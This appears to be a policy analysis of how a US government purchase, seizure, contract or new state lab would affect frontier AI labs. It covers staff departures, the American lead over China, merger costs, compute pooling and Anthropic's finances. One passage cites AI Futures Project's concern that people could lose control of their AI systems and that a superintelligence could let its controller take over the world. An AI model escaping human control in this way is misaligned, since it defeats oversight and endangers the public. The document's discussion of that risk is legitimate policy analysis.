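Suppose a lab has 300 core researchers, and 40 percent are not citizens. Classifying the work as top secret would exclude those 120 researchers. The other 180 would each wait about eight months for clearance if the checks took as long as they did in early 2025, though interim clearances could let some start sooner. The government can give noncitizens with rare skills limited access to classified information, but only up to the secret level.

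The US government has made bigger exceptions for foreign scientists before. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, while Italy and the United States were at war. Officials could also vet a few hundred AI researchers individually, though they would need to trust people whom Harris and Harris consider a serious espionage risk.

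Foreign researchers also depend on visas, so the government can pressure them in a way it can't pressure citizens. It could, for example, speed up renewals for people at labs that cooperate. In jhallard's view, interfering with researchers' visas might do more damage than seizing a lab's equipment, because foreign staff at every lab would wonder whether they were next.

A state could avoid most of these losses by classifying only particular military uses and leaving general research open to everyone. This would suit a government that wanted a share of the profits or a say over releases. A government that took over a lab mainly to stop espionage would probably reject it, because it wants to protect the research methods too.

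### Why more people might stay

Some researchers might prefer a public owner. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to develop AI outside ordinary commercial pressure, and jhallard notes that it attracted leading researchers while offering them little chance of getting rich. People who think companies are racing too fast might welcome a government that slowed down and put safety first. They would be much less likely to stay for a project to build autonomous weapons. Who stayed would therefore depend on what the state planned to do, and it could ask researchers whether they would stay before it bought the lab.

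Whether staff stay also depends on how the state takes control. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to block a sale, so a purchase would need their support, and they could then stay and explain the decision to their staff. If the state seized the company instead, they might be the first to resign. Employees would also have fewer places to go if the government took over every leading lab at once, although the richest could retire.

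AI could also reduce the number of people a lab needs. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's production code goes through Claude before it is merged, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), and engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. In Mowshowitz's reading of its stock-market filing, the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI.

OpenAI published more direct evidence in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over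 250 working days.

The 46 percent figure excludes work that researchers kept for themselves, which may include the most difficult decisions, such as which idea deserves a large training run. It also doesn't measure success on projects that take weeks. If a project required five tasks in a row, each depending on the one before and each with a 46 percent chance of success, agents would finish it without help only about 2 percent of the time (0.46 to the fifth power), assuming independent failures and no retries. Someone would also still have to notice which tasks the agents got wrong.

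Even so, the share doubled in seven months. As agents do more of the research, they also leave records of what they tried, so knowledge that once existed only in people's heads may end up in files that a state could copy. The agents run on the lab's weights, so a government that took the weights and the records would also get the agents that do part of the research.

This is also jhallard's main doubt about the argument. A lab that depends on 200 researchers can fall apart under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives and a lot of automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. The government could then gain control by replacing a few managers. On this view, the government would do better to wait than to force a takeover now.

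Waiting for AI to replace staff is also risky, because the last few people it cannot replace might have more bargaining power than 200 researchers do today. Automation also depends on the staff who build it. Macrohard, a big xAI project to automate software engineering and office work, stalled after its engineers left.

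## How much lead each route would lose

Resignations and slower work at a captured lab would reduce a national lead that is already fairly short. Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. A takeover that set American labs back by three months would eliminate almost half of that lead.

### How far ahead American models are

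Recent estimates run from about one month to eight.

| Chinese model | Test | Date | Months behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best at each time | Epoch AI's broad index | Average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government tests of many abilities | April 2026 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | British government hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
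| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's broad index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the British tests. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and scaling01 calculated both gaps for Kimi K3.

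Epoch AI's broad index puts models that took different tests on one scale. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent. Each test also has a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then roughly:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Analysts then express a gap in months by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's capability. Two models rarely match exactly, so scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models that had come out 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. Drawing a smooth trend line through each country's best models gave a gap of 6.1 months.

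The choice of tests affects the estimated lead more than the choice of line does. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. The model also beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at coding the visible part of websites, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated its release as a turning point. But in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A government that cares mostly about cyberattacks should therefore assume a longer lead than one that cares about office software.

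Developers can also tune their models to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public tests but 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

Some widely quoted gaps are differences in scores, which are a poor measure of time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. A 3-point gap equals two months if the leader gains 1.5 points a month, but six months if it gains half a point a month.

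### Models the labs have not released

These comparisons use publicly released models. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful unreleased models, according to insiders quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The insiders did not say how many months ahead those models are.

Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Selected organizations got the model on April 7. The public got Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates is about as capable, on June 9. These dates suggest that the public waited roughly three and a half months for a comparable model, although the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later tested.

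If Chinese labs released their models immediately, the real American lead would be about 10.5 months instead of seven. They probably hold some back too, so the real lead is likely between those two figures.

Labs may wait longer to release their models. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a public launch requires safeguards, customer software and legal work, which distract a lab from research. A state that bought or seized a lab would get its unreleased models at once. A state that contracted with a lab would get them only if the lab agreed, and one that built a new lab would not get them.

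### A formula for the lead

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a takeover would do:

Lead afterwards = lead before − (months of disruption × share of progress lost) + months gained by pooling

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and a takeover makes its labs work at half speed for six months. Before any gain from pooling, the result is:

7 − (6 × 0.5) = 4 months

Half speed matches jhallard's guess that a lab would take twice as long to retrain a model under a government order. The six months are an assumption. If the lead were four months, the smallest in Epoch AI's data, the same takeover would leave a lead of one month.

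The formula assumes that Chinese labs keep working at their usual pace, which they might not. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese lab Z.ai was late with its next flagship model, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. On November 19, a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centers. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that compute entirely. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

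If every Chinese lab also worked at half speed during the six-month disruption, the American lead would stay at seven months. A government that planned a takeover would therefore lose less of its lead by tightening export controls first.

The formula also assumes that the takeover disrupts every leading American lab. Suppose the state takes over only the best lab, which falls from seven months ahead of China to four. If the second-best American lab was one month behind the best and carries on as before, it is still six months ahead of China. The country's lead shrinks by only one month, but the state now owns a lab two months behind its American rival.

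### What two mergers cost

Google merged two of its research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, on April 20, 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, and Google had nothing as good. By May 10 the merged lab was training a new model, Gemini. It released the first versions on December 6, but the largest one, which was roughly as good as GPT-4, wasn't available to the public until February 8, 2024.

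That was nearly ten months after the merger. A full training run and the work that follows it take about seven months, so the merger delayed Google by at most about three months, and other problems may have caused some of that delay. Google was close to the frontier by May 2024. In November 2025, its Gemini 3 Pro was at or near the frontier, with a score of 154 on the broad index in the data from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

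xAI was already behind when it merged with SpaceX in February 2026, yet it drew level with OpenAI's best model six months later. Over that period xAI made progress faster than its rivals, despite losing all its remaining co-founders except Musk. It might have done even better without the merger, but nobody can tell from one case.

Together, the two mergers suggest a loss of between zero and three months. A government takeover would probably lose more time. Google already owned both groups it merged, and Musk already controlled both of his companies, so employees didn't have to worry about a new kind of owner, security clearances or federal pay limits. Both labs also kept full access to money and chips.

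### Whether one big lab would be faster

The main argument for merging the labs is that research needs a lot of compute and separate labs waste some of theirs on the same work. In April 2026, Epoch AI pointed out that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute the year before as two Chinese labs, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), put together. Labs with less compute find it harder to run experiments. Separate labs also duplicate a lot of work. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and the others work out what it did and copy it, whereas researchers in a merged lab could read the code.

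The gain from extra compute depends on how long the lab would otherwise have waited to get it:

Months gained = months for compute to double × log₂(compute after ÷ compute before) × share of progress that comes from compute

Suppose a lab's compute doubles every 12 months and half of its progress comes from having more compute. A merger that doubled the compute available for its main research would put it six months ahead of schedule. A merger that added only a third would save about 2.5 months:

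12 × log₂(4 ÷ 3) × 0.5 ≈ 2.5

The smaller figure is more realistic because most of the labs' chips serve paying customers, and the rest are in different data centers and are often of different types. Software written for Google's chips has to be adapted to run on Nvidia's. The merged lab would also have to finish a large training run before it had a better model, so for most of the first year the country would see the disruption and none of the gain.

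The argument against merging is that nobody knows which idea will work next. Suppose three labs try different approaches, and each has a 30 percent chance of a major advance in a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent

A merged lab that backed only one of these approaches would have a 30 percent chance of success. It could fund all three, but managers under pressure to save compute would be tempted to drop the one that looked least promising. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and says each began when a frontier lab jumped ahead with new research.

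Competition also makes labs hurry. Google had two strong research groups and plenty of chips before 2023, but it merged them only after OpenAI had overtaken both. A national lab would still have Chinese rivals, but officials could ignore a foreign competitor more easily than a company could ignore losing customers.

Pooling is therefore most useful when everyone agrees that the next step is to build a much bigger version of something that already works. At other times, it could easily slow the country down, even if nobody resigned.

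### Comparing the routes

The table below starts from a seven-month lead. The other inputs are rough guesses. The estimates for purchase and seizure assume that the state takes over all the leading labs and merges them.

| Route | Months of disruption | Share of progress lost | Months lost | Months gained by pooling | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 9 | One third | 3 | 2.5 | 6.5 months |
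| Seizure | 12 | One half | 6 | 1 | 2 months |
| Contracting | 6 | One tenth | 0.6 | 0 | 6.4 months |
| New state lab | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 7 months |

Purchase preserves about as much of the lead as contracting does, but only because of the assumed gain from pooling. Without that gain, purchase would leave a lead of four months. The lead could be even shorter if the merged lab missed an advance that one of the separate labs would have made.

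Seizure would lose the most lead because more people would probably leave and the rest would have less reason to work hard. It also gains less from pooling, since a lab that has lost many of its researchers can't make full use of extra chips. If the starting lead were four months instead of seven, seizure would put the United States a month behind China. Seizure would be much safer with a 12-month lead, since seven months would remain. Anthropic thinks stricter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, although the company would benefit from both policies.

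Contracting reduces the lead only slightly because the lab keeps its owners, staff and customers. The loss comes from chips and researchers that the lab moves to government work. A contract that took a third of a lab's best researchers would reduce the lead much more, unless the government work also improved the lab's other models.

Building a new state lab would not reduce the national lead if the private labs carried on undisturbed, but the government's own model would lag behind theirs. If the state lab were 12 months behind the best American company, and that company were seven months ahead of China, the state's model would be five months behind China's best. A government that had to run its own model in a crisis could therefore have a worse one than its main rival.

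A new lab could also slow the private labs by hiring their researchers or buying chips they need. If it reduced their progress by a tenth for a year, the national lead would fall to 5.8 months.

### Whether a lost month now costs more

The best score on the broad index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A lab that misses a month of work therefore loses nearly twice as much capability as it would have before the change.

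Progress could speed up again as AI does more of the research. Suppose that American labs double their pace. The effect of a takeover on the lead then depends on whether China speeds up too. Measure progress in months at the old pace, and suppose again that a takeover makes American labs work at half speed for six months:

| | American progress | Chinese progress | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
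| No takeover, China at the old pace | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| Takeover, China at the old pace | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| No takeover, China also twice as fast | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Takeover, China also twice as fast | 6 | 12 | −6 |

Whether or not China has also sped up, the United States loses as much progress in the takeover as it would have made in six months at the old pace. If China is still at the old pace, however, the United States only misses a chance to extend its lead. In calendar months, the formula would give a loss of three months in either case, so it understates what the United States gives up when progress speeds up.

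Disruption can also compound. A lab that finishes its next model late gets that model's help with research late, which delays the model after it. But a takeover might do less damage if AI does much of the research, because the lab would depend less on staff who might resign.

### If delay is a benefit

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends giving up the lead. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and then put off superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. AI research would be public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. AI Futures Project expects that the winner of a race would have little lead and would not slow down on its own, and that people would lose control of their AI systems.

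This view reverses the ranking of the routes. Seizing all the labs becomes attractive because it slows them the most. A new state lab is the worst choice, since it leaves the companies racing and might add another competitor.

A takeover by one country can't delay AI for long. Suppose American labs are seven months ahead of China. If they lose three months, the world gets a given model three months later. If they lose ten, China builds it first, and the delay is only seven months. By itself, the United States can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead, plus however long it can slow China, so a delay until 2040 would require an international agreement.

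State ownership might make such an agreement easier, because one owner could order every American lab to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but argues that a centralized project should keep the option of abandoning the race. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends letting both staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause, and giving a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs.

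A planned pause is much better than the same delay caused by disruption. In both cases the country might lose three months of its lead, but during a pause researchers could spend the time on safety. In jhallard's scenario, safety researchers are probably the first to resign after a takeover, so the lab would become slower and less careful.

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly because he thinks a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution. He argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead matters for safety. The AI Futures Project agrees that racing is dangerous. But while Aschenbrenner would gain time by staying ahead, the AI Futures Project doubts that a leader would use that time to slow down.

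A government can also slow the labs without owning them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a law that would make each lab wait before using a new model to help build a better one. The wait could be 60 to 90 days at first. Patel would also require the lab to release the model to the public during that time. If China had no similar rule, each wait could use up to two or three months of the American lead, but the state would not have to pay for the labs or risk losing their staff.

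AI Futures Project also worries that whoever controls the first superintelligence could effectively take over the world. Buying or seizing every American lab would give one government that power, so doing it to reduce the earlier danger could increase this one.

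## The commercial revenue that pays for development

A lab could also lose its customers in a takeover. In 2026, customer payments covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs. At its third-quarter pace, the company takes in about $68 billion a year and spends about $39 billion on research. A state owner could continue this research without new money from Congress if it kept every customer, but would need about $39 billion a year if it stopped selling.

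### Where Anthropic's money goes

Usage charges brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21 percent, according to the research firm Sacra. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users.

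Compute is the largest expense. It cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Tully put $5.6 billion of that in the second quarter, and Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third. In the table, "other costs" means all expenses except compute, such as pay, marketing and donations.

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
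|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third, although its revenue had grown by almost half. The company, quoted by Rijo, attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of spending on short-term compute, about half of the quarter's compute bill, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic's margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

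Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that research and development used most of Anthropic's first-half compute and that serving customers used less than a third. Customers had a larger share in 2025, when Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion for customers, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the finished models, used less than half of research compute at all three companies it studied, including the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments, so a government that budgeted only for one big training run would leave out most of the cost.

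Mowshowitz calculates that by October Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Its share sales in November added $117.6 billion, based on Anthropic's announcement, and it will need much of this money for more compute.

### Why an $80 billion loss used no cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. About $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge on its convertible notes.

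Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for 100 million shares. At $10 a share, the shares are worth as much as the loan. If the price rises to $30, the company owes the investor something worth $3 billion, and it has to record the $2 billion increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. Anthropic's reported losses were so large because investors had become much more optimistic about it.

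The gap between losses and cash flow widened in the third quarter. Over nine months, the net loss reached $104 billion, including $94 billion of these charges, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Sacra puts the operating loss for the same period at $1.26 billion and operating cash flow at $6.6 billion. Stock-based pay and some of the donations count as expenses but don't use cash. Interest on the company's savings and advance payments from customers probably explain some of the remaining difference.

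A state owner would therefore not need $80 billion every six months to keep the lab running.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has depended much more on investors. Its 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Almost half of that spending went to Microsoft. If a state had owned OpenAI that year and kept every customer, it would still have had to cover an operating loss of $20.9 billion, minus any non-cash expenses.

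In 2026 OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue has probably grown too, so the 2025 loss is a poor guide to what a state would have to pay now.

xAI burned $6.4 billion in 2025, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in October that its parent, SpaceX, had made its first profit as a public company, driven by the AI business. Some of that business consists of renting computers to competitors, including Google and Anthropic. Anthropic alone pays SpaceX $15 billion a year. If a government took over Anthropic and moved its work to federal data centers, xAI's parent would lose a major source of income.

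### How much Congress would have to provide

The following estimate is for Anthropic. It holds research spending at the third-quarter rate and rests on six assumptions:

1. Revenue stays at four times the third-quarter figure, or $68 billion a year, and compute costs nearly $40 billion.
2. Serving customers takes 30 percent of the compute, or $12 billion, and research takes the other $28 billion. The 30 percent is based on Downing's "less than a third".
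3. Other costs are about $23 billion a year, leaving out the donation charge. Half of this, just over $11 billion, pays for research staff and other research expenses, and the other half for sales and support. The equal split is a guess.
4. The state replaces stock-based pay with the same amount of cash. Those other costs already include it.
5. Domestic customers provide 60 percent of revenue. This is also a guess.
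6. The costs of serving and selling fall in proportion to sales, and the lab can use the freed compute for research.

Research then costs $39 billion a year. Sales bring in $45 billion after the costs of serving and selling. If k is the share of sales that the lab keeps, the annual appropriation in billions of dollars is:

Appropriation = 39 − 45 × k

| Billions of dollars a year | Sells to everyone | Sells only to domestic customers | Stops selling |
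|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Sales and support | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Compute currently used for customers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Minus compute freed for research | 0 | −5 | −12 |
| Minus revenue | −68 | −41 | 0 |
| Needed from Congress | Nothing, with 6 left over | 12 | 39 |

The state could not simply cancel the freed compute, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its long-term capacity even if it goes unused. But in the third quarter, the company was also renting short-term compute at a rate of $20 billion a year. It could move research onto the machines that used to serve customers and let the short-term rentals end. This could save more than $12 billion, since short-term compute costs more for the same capacity.

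If the freed chips were unsuitable for research, the state would still have to pay for them. The bill would then be $51 billion if it stopped selling, or $17 billion if it sold only to domestic customers.

Even $39 billion is more than the Department of Energy had committed to all its management and operating contracts in fiscal 2023. Congress could provide less if the state dropped research aimed only at commercial products. But $39 billion would not keep the lab at the frontier for long. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's compute spending is also growing quickly, tripling each year. If Anthropic's spending on research compute kept quadrupling each year, that alone would reach about $110 billion a year by the fall of 2027. A company hopes to pay for such growth with higher sales, but a state lab without customers would have to ask Congress for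 all the money.

Budgeting would be difficult even if a government owner kept selling the lab's services. Anthropic projected $10.9 billion of revenue for the second quarter, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and took in about $650 million more than that. A shortfall of the same size would be harder to manage, since federal agencies usually have to request money more than a year in advance.

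### Whether customers would stay

Under the same assumptions, the lab would need public money if it lost more than 13 percent of its sales. Anthropic's five largest customers provided 21 percent of its third-quarter revenue, according to Sacra. If only those five left, Congress would have to provide about $3.5 billion a year.

Anthropic's customers could leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. On September 30, they had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future services, less than one quarter's revenue.

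Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026 give some idea of how customers might react. The company told a court that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation could cost it billions of dollars, though it had an incentive to emphasize possible harm. Business adoption of Claude reportedly rose afterwards, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. Sales might have grown faster without it, but the dispute didn't drive away most customers.

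Customers might still not accept a state owner. Some may have trusted Anthropic more because it had refused the Pentagon's demands, which a government-owned lab could hardly do.

The June export-control order affected customers more directly, because it took away Anthropic's two newest models. Revenue growth then slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. It's hard to tell how much the order contributed. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models were less useful than some rivals' and people disliked several versions of Claude Opus. Price cuts and discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Nor can we tell from the company's total revenue how many foreign customers left or used Claude less.

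Foreign customers would have good reasons to leave a US government lab even if it never cut them off. A European aircraft maker might not want to send its designs to the government that supports Boeing. The company could run an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

Some American customers might leave too. A law firm suing a federal agency would hesitate to put its case files into a system the government owned. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. If customers will switch over a conflict of interest like that, some would probably switch over a conflict with the government.

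The state could reassure customers by keeping the lab as a separate company and making it illegal for officials to see customer data without a warrant. It could also order federal agencies to use the lab's models. This would raise the lab's revenue, but the money would come from elsewhere in the federal budget, so taxpayers would save only if the agencies had planned to buy AI anyway.

### Investors in the other labs

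If the government took over one lab, investors in the others would worry that theirs might be next. Suppose a rival lab would be worth $1 trillion without any risk of a takeover, and investors expect $600 billion in compensation if the government takes it. If they raise their estimate of the chance of a takeover from 5 to 25 percent, the lab's value falls from $980 billion to $900 billion. To raise $50 billion, the lab would then have to sell 5.6 percent of its shares rather than 5.1 percent.

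That wouldn't be a disaster, but the damage would be greater if investors expected no compensation for their shares. The same change in risk would then cut the lab's value from $950 billion to $750 billion. Fair compensation in the first takeover would therefore help the remaining private labs raise money.

Epoch AI explains that institutions also lend money for Anthropic's compute because the lab promises long-term payments and established companies such as Google and Broadcom make those payments more dependable. In late 2026, this arrangement works well enough that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of compute.

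A takeover could make lenders more cautious. IREN paid two percentage points more interest when it borrowed to serve riskier customers. The same increase on $100 billion of debt would cost rival labs $2 billion a year. The lab the state took over might borrow more cheaply than before, since lenders would expect the government to support it.

A takeover would also affect foreign governments. Singapore's state-owned Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May, according to an announcement published by GIC, another Singaporean state investor. If the US government paid them too little for their stakes, they might stop investing in American labs or take the dispute to arbitration.

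But rivals could also benefit from a takeover. If a state-owned Anthropic stopped selling, customers who pay it $68 billion a year would need another supplier. OpenAI and Google could gain far more revenue, and this might matter more to their investors than the fear that their company would be taken over next. A takeover would probably hurt investment most if the government kept selling to the first lab's customers and also threatened the other companies.

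Talk of public ownership has had little visible effect on investment. Anthropic raised its $117.6 billion in November, five months after Trump and Sanders had both suggested the idea. Investors may have thought that neither man's idea would become policy.

### Usage data and taxes

Customers show a lab where its models fail. An engineer at a bank may notice that a coding agent breaks old software, and a hospital may find that the same agent mixes up two units of measurement. Companies often bar a lab from training on their data, but the lab can still learn from complaints and from which tasks users abandon. It can then build its own examples of those failures.

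A state lab that stopped selling its models could ask federal workers to use them. The government has about two million civilian employees, many with difficult and varied jobs, so their feedback would be a reasonable substitute for some kinds of customer feedback. It would be less useful for learning what commercial software developers or foreign-language users need.

Customers also reveal how people misuse a model. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. A lab without outside users would have fewer cases of misuse to study, but also much less to prevent.

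Buying Anthropic would cost the federal government little tax revenue, because the company has little operating profit to tax and the government would receive any profits as its owner. California would lose more, because it generally can't tax the income of a federally owned company, though it could still tax the staff's income.

The Treasury would also recover some of the purchase price by taxing the sellers' gains. For example, if Amazon sold the government all the shares from its convertible notes at the December 4 price, it would owe about $43 billion in federal corporate tax, which is 21 percent of its gain of about $205 billion. Amazon would otherwise have paid much of this tax later, and sellers that are pension funds or foreign governments would owe little or nothing.

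### Profits for the public

People who favor public ownership can argue that most of these losses would become gains, because if customers stayed, the state would receive the profits that now go to shareholders. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. At the third quarter's adjusted margin of 15 percent, that would yield $12 billion a year. The adjusted figure leaves out stock-based pay, so a state that replaced stock with cash would receive less.

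The profits would be small compared with the cost of buying the firm. A lab with a 15 percent margin would need sales of about $650 billion a year to cover the interest on its purchase price. If the courts allowed it, a government could avoid that interest by getting its shares through a tax like the one Sanders proposes.

Margins could also rise. Under the assumptions above, each additional dollar of sales leaves about 66 cents after the costs of serving and selling. If sales doubled from $68 billion while research spending stayed the same, the surplus would grow from $6 billion to $51 billion. In practice, competition would force a lab to cut prices or spend more on research to keep its customers.

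A state owner could spend the surplus on work that no customer will pay for. It could run AI agents that repair free software used by hospitals and water companies, or search for antibiotics that doctors would hold in reserve. It could also use a model too dangerous to sell to look for ways to make such models safer, under tight security. A private lab earns nothing directly from a model it can't release, so it has less reason to keep paying for this research.

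The government does not have to own a lab to fund any of this. At the price Microsoft negotiated with IREN, $12 billion would rent more than a gigawatt of compute for a year, and a contractor could do the work. Ownership makes the most difference when a lab refuses a contract or when the government wants all of the lab's best researchers at once.

A state that depended on the profits would also have a conflict of interest. Japan's finance ministry must by law own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, so it earns dividends from cigarettes while the government tries to discourage smoking. A US government that owned an AI lab could face a similar conflict if a profitable model had worrying safety test results, because delaying its release could cause a shortfall in the federal budget.
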